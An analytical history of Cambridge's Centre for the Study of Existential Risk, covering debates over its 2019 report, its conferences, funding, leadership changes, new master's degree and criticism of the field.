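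Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's co-director, conceded much of this. He wrote that CSER had no official position and that he knew of nobody there who believed, on current evidence, that biodiversity loss was a direct existential risk. He leaned towards Kareiva and Carranza's view and did not think 80,000 Hours should make conservation a top priority. But he thought it was worth studying how biodiversity loss might interact with climate change and the overuse of resources, since nobody knew what the worst plausible case was. He also cited an EU document that put possible losses at 7% of world GDP a year. The critic replied that the estimate was extremely uncertain, and that many bad policies are expensive without threatening humanity.

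By this point they disagreed more about political attention than about ecology. The critic argued that Dasgupta's influence was a drawback because politicians have little attention to spare for existential risk and he might distract them from the real dangers. Another comment raised the question of whether people concerned with existential risk should take whatever opportunities policymakers offer or press only for action on the biggest risks.

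Ó hÉigeartaigh denied that attention was fixed in this way. The government already planned to work on biodiversity, so Dasgupta would not take time from anything else. Dasgupta's work would also show officials that people connected with existential risk research were competent and trustworthy, which could help when CSER raised less familiar dangers. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the field needed "purists", but that it was too early to press governments for hard choices on advanced AI.

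He was probably right about attention, because a government that wants a review of biodiversity will appoint another economist if Dasgupta refuses, and its officials would not otherwise be working on AI or engineered viruses. But this also means the review would have gone ahead without CSER, so the appointment is a poor highlight for the centre. The argument about trust is plausible but very hard to test. Larks had doubted a similar argument about AI, that expertise in near-term problems would bring influence over long-term ones.

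Belfield later clarified that he meant a "risk factor", something that makes other disasters more likely or more damaging, and promised papers on the subject. The critic replied that every serious political and economic problem is a risk factor in this sense, and that what matters is the size of the effect. He said he had seen no evidence that biodiversity loss was among the largest such factors, and nobody at CSER gave him an estimate.

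### The Dasgupta Review and CSER's later work

The British Treasury published the Dasgupta Review in February 2021. The Review's central argument is that nature is an asset, like roads or skills, and that people are running it down by taking more from it than it can replace. GDP counts the income from cutting down a forest but not the loss of the forest, so Dasgupta wanted governments to include nature when measuring wealth. The online notes *Biodiversity* list other recommendations, such as using technology and price changes to make food and energy production sustainable.

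Dasgupta kept to his usual economic approach, as Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted. The critic's fear that the review would present biodiversity as a rival to the largest existential risks proved mostly unfounded. Other scholars have mostly used the review as a source on environmental decline. *The biodiversity crisis and global justice*, for example, cites it for a 70% fall in populations of birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians over half a century. Such figures are normally averages across monitored populations, so they do not mean that 70% of the animals have gone.

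CSER's researchers took up the wider question in *Assessing climate change's contribution to global catastrophic risk* (2021), by Beard, Kemp, Belfield and others. The paper describes how failing ecosystems and failing societies might make each other worse. For instance, a bad harvest could cause political conflict, which could then prevent people from protecting the land they farm. This is the mechanism the critic had asked for in 2019. But the paper offers a framework for assessing the risk without estimating its size, so his main question remained open.

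Sceptics on the EA Forum were not persuaded. *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* argued that people would closely manage the few species they needed long before 99% of species had died out. It held that only a war, an engineered disease or some other catastrophe could bring the world to that point, and that ecological collapse would then be a late effect of that catastrophe. The argument is strong against the claim that ecological collapse would cause human extinction, but weaker against concern about a combination of smaller failures, which CSER's researchers had come to emphasise.

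### The report on business school rankings

Readers had similar doubts about Quigley's report on business school rankings. Belfield defended it, arguing that climate change contributes to existential risk and that business schools could teach future leaders to act more sustainably. One commenter broke this argument into four steps: climate change is a large risk factor, greener businesses are an effective way to reduce it, teaching makes businesses greener, and rankings change what schools teach. The commenter accepted the last step but doubted the others, and suggested that carbon taxes or campaigns aimed at companies would be more direct.

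The commenter also warned of a "good-by-association fallacy", in which a project seems valuable because an existential risk centre lists it beside more relevant work. This is a good criticism of the April report, where the rankings appear among the main highlights with no explanation of how they relate to existential risk.

Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Quigley had done most of the work in 2018 for Cambridge's Judge Business School, when she was only an outside collaborator of CSER. She joined CSER's payroll in January 2019, the month the report came out, and the centre added its name to it. He thought the work was good and brought useful contacts. He also noted that academic centres can't always choose projects solely for their effect on existential risk, because some funders restrict how their money is spent. Quigley had since moved on to higher-priority work.

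The timing makes it doubtful that the report prompted the *Financial Times* to review its method, and any influence the report did have should be credited mainly to the business school project. In 2023 the newspaper moved in the direction Quigley wanted, reducing the weight of salaries in its main MBA ranking and adding a measure of schools' carbon footprints. By then four years had passed, and many other people had been asking business schools to take climate change more seriously.

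## Conference, funding and leadership from 2018 to 2026

CSER's April 2019 report does not describe the centre's finances or mention a change of leadership that had taken effect that month. Its only reference to the centre's main conference is an announcement of the next one. Later documents supply most of this missing information, though few give sums of money.

### The Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk

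CSER started this conference in 2016 and has planned one every two years since. The first had a day each on AI, environmental damage and bioengineering, according to CSER's list of past conferences. Its speakers included Peter Kareiva, whose later paper featured in the dispute over biodiversity.

The second conference met at Jesus College, Cambridge, on 17 and 18 April 2018, with about eighty invited participants. It focused more on the difficulty of studying existential risk than on any particular danger. As Rhodes explained in *Introduction to the 2018 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2019), it dealt with four problems: how to evaluate research and its impact, how to find evidence, how to decide what the field should cover, and how to communicate. The problem of evaluating impact also affects CSER's half-yearly reports, because nobody can observe a prevented catastrophe.

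*Outside Jesus College, Cambridge, April 2018* (2018), by a visual artist who took part, describes several of the talks. Seth Baum presented a model of the probability of nuclear war, and Tamsin Edwards discussed Antarctic ice and sea levels. Karin Kuhlemann contrasted "sexy" risks, such as climate change, with unfashionable ones, such as overpopulation and the disappearance of insects. In the afternoons, participants chose between two workshops.

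Baum also discussed how to assess disasters that have never happened, according to CSER's *Making the Most of Limited Evidence In Global Catastrophic Risk Analysis (CCCR2018)*. He argued that the absence of past disasters is still some evidence about the risk, and that people can often decide what to do without calculating the risk in detail. For example, a government can sensibly guard its nuclear forces against false alarms without knowing whether the yearly chance of war is one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

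The conference does not seem to have reached any joint conclusion. CSER published Beard and Rhodes's report on it more than a year later. In their summary, they claimed that the meeting had helped researchers to identify practical challenges, recognise what they were doing well and build links with other fields, but listed no agreed findings. This is a modest but reasonable result for two days of talks among people from a dozen disciplines.

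CSER planned the next conference for 6 and 7 April 2020 but had to postpone it because of the pandemic. The table shows the meetings from 2018 onwards.

| Dates | Place | Who could attend | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–18 April 2018 | Jesus College | About 80 people, by invitation | Problems of studying existential risk |
| 16–19 November 2020 | Online | Invited participants | The field since Rees's 2003 book *Our Final Century* |
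| 19–21 April 2022 | Jesus College and online | Anyone, online | Future risks, past catastrophes and global responses |
| 17–18 September 2024 | Central Cambridge | Ticket holders | Links between risks, and how to govern them |
| 17–18 September 2026 (scheduled) | Magdalene College | Ticket holders | Governance |

The conference gradually became more open. In 2020 CSER held it online but kept it invitation-only, because discussion would be easier in a small group (*Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2020*, 2020). It put the talks on its website afterwards. Two years later, Belfield invited EA Forum readers to join online at no charge (*Free to attend*, 2022).

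The 2024 meeting sold out, according to CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024). The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026* (2026) lists prices of £120, or £60 for students. Paid attendance is better evidence of the conference's value than a list of invited guests, because people who pay to attend presumably find it useful.

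### The budget and reserves in 2018 and 2019

Larks's annual reviews contain the financial figures that CSER's reports lack. In 2018 Larks used "very rough numbers" from the centre to estimate a budget of about $1 million a year and reserves of 1.25 years. The 2019 review gives more exact figures of £789,000 spent in 2017–18 and £801,000 in 2018–19, so CSER's budget was almost flat over the period of the April report. CSER planned to spend about £1.1 million in 2019–20 and £880,000 in 2020–21.

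Larks estimated reserves by dividing an organisation's cash and grants by the part of its coming budget that committed funding did not already cover. A result of 1.25 means the centre could continue at its planned size for about fifteen months without raising new money. Larks thought a year was usually plenty of time to find more.

That is too optimistic for a university centre that hires on fixed-term grants. Such a centre can't move its money freely between people and projects, so an average of fifteen months may conceal one researcher with three years left and another with three months. The posts that CSER announced in September 2019 show how much the terms varied:

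- The Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge, paid for a post on global justice until 2023.
- The Grantham Foundation, an environmental funder, paid for 36 months of work on population and sustainability.
- The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for most of a 12-month post on responsible innovation.

A centre may also need the money for a whole contract before it can hire anyone. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, told Larks that its university had this rule. Money that looks like a reserve may therefore already be committed to somebody's salary for the next three years. Fifteen months of reserves also gives little security to researchers, who have to start looking for another job well before their contracts end.

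By 2019 Larks had accepted that the measure might not mean much for CSER. The centre expected its reserves to start falling in early 2021, and all its existing grants were due to end by mid-2024.

### The grants for 2019 to 2024

A five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust funded CSER's next period, with matching money from philanthropists and foundations. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes gave no sums but thanked ten funders by name, including Templeton, Grantham, the Future of Life Institute Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

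The announcement described the grant as marking CSER's shift from a "start-up" to an established part of the university. This was premature, because a five-year grant only postponed the question of whether CSER would become permanent. At the end of 2024, CSER was still trying to secure its future at Cambridge.

The Templeton money paid for the project A Science of Global Risk, which ran from December 2019 to November 2022 under Rees's direction. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, the researchers were to forecast risks and model the connections between them, design policies with the people who would use them, and build an audience for the work. The money also paid for the 2020 conference. CSER's first hires for the project were Lara Mani, who studied how to communicate risks; Clarissa Rios Rojas, who worked on public policy; and a part-time research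 assistant for Rees.

CSER soon used the new money to expand its staff. In its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020), it reported that six more researchers had joined in the months before September 2020. They worked on undetected epidemics, the evaluation of AI systems, military uses of biotechnology, the governance of AI, global justice, and AI ethics. Ó hÉigeartaigh had mentioned restrictions on how centres may spend their grants, which probably explain some of this variety.

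In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks and best known for its work on AI, announced a $1 million grant to CSER, slightly less than the centre had spent in 2018–19. The institute's earlier support had paid for a five-year director's post, according to its *University of Cambridge* (2023). CSER's interests are much broader than AI. The same page credits it with 24 publications in 2022, and the two it names concern catastrophic climate change and volcanic eruptions.

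### What replaced the grants

The most important new funding came from Carl Feinberg, an American software entrepreneur and friend of Rees. He gave a multi-million-dollar endowment for the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk, which the university announced in 2025. Unlike the earlier grants, the endowment can fund the post indefinitely, because the university invests the money and spends the returns.

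In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees called the gift "a step towards" making CSER permanent. He was right to be cautious, because one endowed chair does not replace the grants that paid for a dozen or so fixed-term researchers, and CSER's new director, S.M. Amadae, said in the same article that she hoped to raise more gifts of that size. The gift gave CSER a small permanent core and made it somewhat less dependent on short grants, but it still had to raise money for most of its research.

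### Changes of leadership

Catherine Rhodes became Executive Director in April 2019, responsible for CSER's research and operations. Ó hÉigeartaigh became Co-Director and took charge of AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that CSER ran with CFI. Simon Beard became Academic Programme Manager. CSER did not announce these changes until its September report, although Belfield posted the April report after they had taken effect. Other slips in the April report suggest that he may have worked from an older draft.

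CSER advertised for a new director in July 2022, and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the centre on an interim basis until summer 2023. He then stayed on to focus on AI governance and safety. Belfield was still publicising CSER's events in March 2022, five years after he joined.

The search took most of a year. In May 2023 CSER (2023) announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would take over in July. He had run a research programme on planetary threats and used data science to study government secrecy. His earlier book *Fatal Misconception* criticised the movement to control population growth, which was unusual for the head of a centre whose researchers often discussed the dangers of a growing population.

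Connelly left after about eighteen months, well short of the five years CSER had funding for. Columbia had offered him a post as Vice Dean for AI Initiatives, according to CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), and he remained on CSER's advisory board. CSER offered his successor only one year at first, full-time or part-time, with secondment from another employer allowed. It hoped to use that time to make the case for a permanent director's post, which would depend on the success of its new master's degree.

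Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025. She studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to manage catastrophic risks. She had previously written a chapter with Avin on AI and nuclear weapons, which CSER listed in its September 2019 report. She was still director in May 2026, after the initial year of her appointment had ended.

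Frequent changes of director harm a small centre, since each new director needs time to learn the job, meet donors and plan research. However, Connelly and Rees began the discussions about the Feinberg gift and Amadae continued them, so at least one long negotiation survived the handover.

### The master's degree and the balance of risks

The new degree, a one-year MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, was CSER's best chance of securing a permanent director. The university advertised for two assistant professors to lead the course, which it described as the world's first full-time postgraduate degree in existential risk studies. Students also give a university a steadier reason to keep a centre than research grants do, because each new class needs teachers.

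The degree's first students were due in October 2025. The following year, the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* called the degree "popular" and sought another lecturer, again for a fixed term. This suggests that recruitment was going well, although a job advertisement is likely to describe a course favourably. By then CSER was part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

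AI was one of several subjects at CSER in this period. The centre's website listed seven research areas in early 2025, including biology, the environment, global justice and how risks affect one another. CSER invited posters on climate, AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics for its 2026 conference, according to C2D3's *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026). In May 2026 Amadae warned of a new nuclear arms race as Cambridge helped launch an open course on nuclear weapons.

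Larks had found the centre's range too wide in 2018 and 2019, and it did not narrow afterwards. But the joint programme with CFI gave AI its own team and leader, which partly addresses the complaint. A donor interested only in AI could look at only that programme.

There is also a reasonable intellectual case for breadth. One session at the 2024 conference was about how a local shock might spread through connected systems and become a global disaster. A centre that studied one danger at a time would probably miss some of these connections. But almost anything can be connected to a global disaster somehow, so breadth is useful only if researchers also judge which connections matter most.

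### "Democratising Risk" and other criticism

By early 2020, CSER's researchers were criticising their own field's methods. A paper in the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* examined how people had estimated the probability of existential disasters and concluded that people in the field often relied on poor estimates when better methods were available.

In December 2021 Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on the advice to the UN in the April 2019 report, published a much broader critique, *Democratising Risk*. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. They used the phrase for a combination of three beliefs: that people should use technology to transform human nature, that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, and that the distant future matters far more than the present. People who hold all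 three may consider it an existential catastrophe if humanity survives happily but never develops advanced technology.

Cremer and Kemp objected that few people share these values, so a small group that does should not decide for everyone which dangers matter and how to respond. They wanted researchers to study the risk of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction, to involve a wider range of people, and to put policies through democratic deliberation. They also worried about the field's dependence on a few rich donors. In an EA Forum post, they wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, partly because of disagreements about whether funders would turn against them and their institutions.

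Defenders of the field replied that many people who work on existential risk do not hold these beliefs, and don't need to. An engineered pandemic would kill people alive today, which is reason enough to prevent it. This is a good answer to the claim that the whole field rests on an unusual philosophy, but a weaker one to the complaint about power, since a donor with ordinary values can still decide which risks receive attention. Democratic deliberation would not automatically solve this, because voters often neglect unlikely disasters.

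The philosophical criticism applies less to CSER than to some other organisations, because the centre also studied global justice and the collapse of civilisation, and Kemp worked there. The criticism about donors applies fully, since one of CSER's founders was also an important source of its funding.

Émile Torres, named as Phil Torres in the April 2019 report, was more hostile. In writings from 2021, Torres argued that longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, was dangerous because it could justify sacrificing people alive today for the sake of vast numbers who might live later. Belfield replied on the EA Forum in March 2021.

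Torres identified a real problem for anyone who simply adds up the wellbeing of everyone who might ever live. But a person can care about future generations and still believe that some acts are wrong whatever their benefits, as most people already do about the present. The argument is therefore stronger against that version of longtermism than against research on existential risk, most of which recommends uncontroversial measures such as better preparation for pandemics.

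CSER later put more emphasis on some of the critics' concerns. In March 2024 its researchers and collaborators signed a statement of principles for the field, whose opening mentions social inequality, political polarisation and the destruction of other species (CSER, 2024). The conference that September included a session on making disaster planning more inclusive. Neither document presents these themes as a reply to Cremer, Kemp or Torres, and CSER had been hiring researchers on global justice since 2019, so the critics may deserve only part of the credit.

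### The end of the reports on the EA Forum

CSER's last four-month report on the EA Forum appears to be the one for May to September 2020. By then the newsletter had 7,615 subscribers and the Twitter account 10,450 followers, both up from a year earlier, while visits to the website had fallen to 9,347 over two months.

The reports continued for longer. CSER's website carried one for May to September 2021, dated 11 January 2022, more than three months after the period ended, whereas Belfield had posted the April 2019 report one day after its period ended. In early 2025 the website still had separate pages for reports and newsletters. These gave followers much of the same news, but without the kind of public debate that had followed the April 2019 report.
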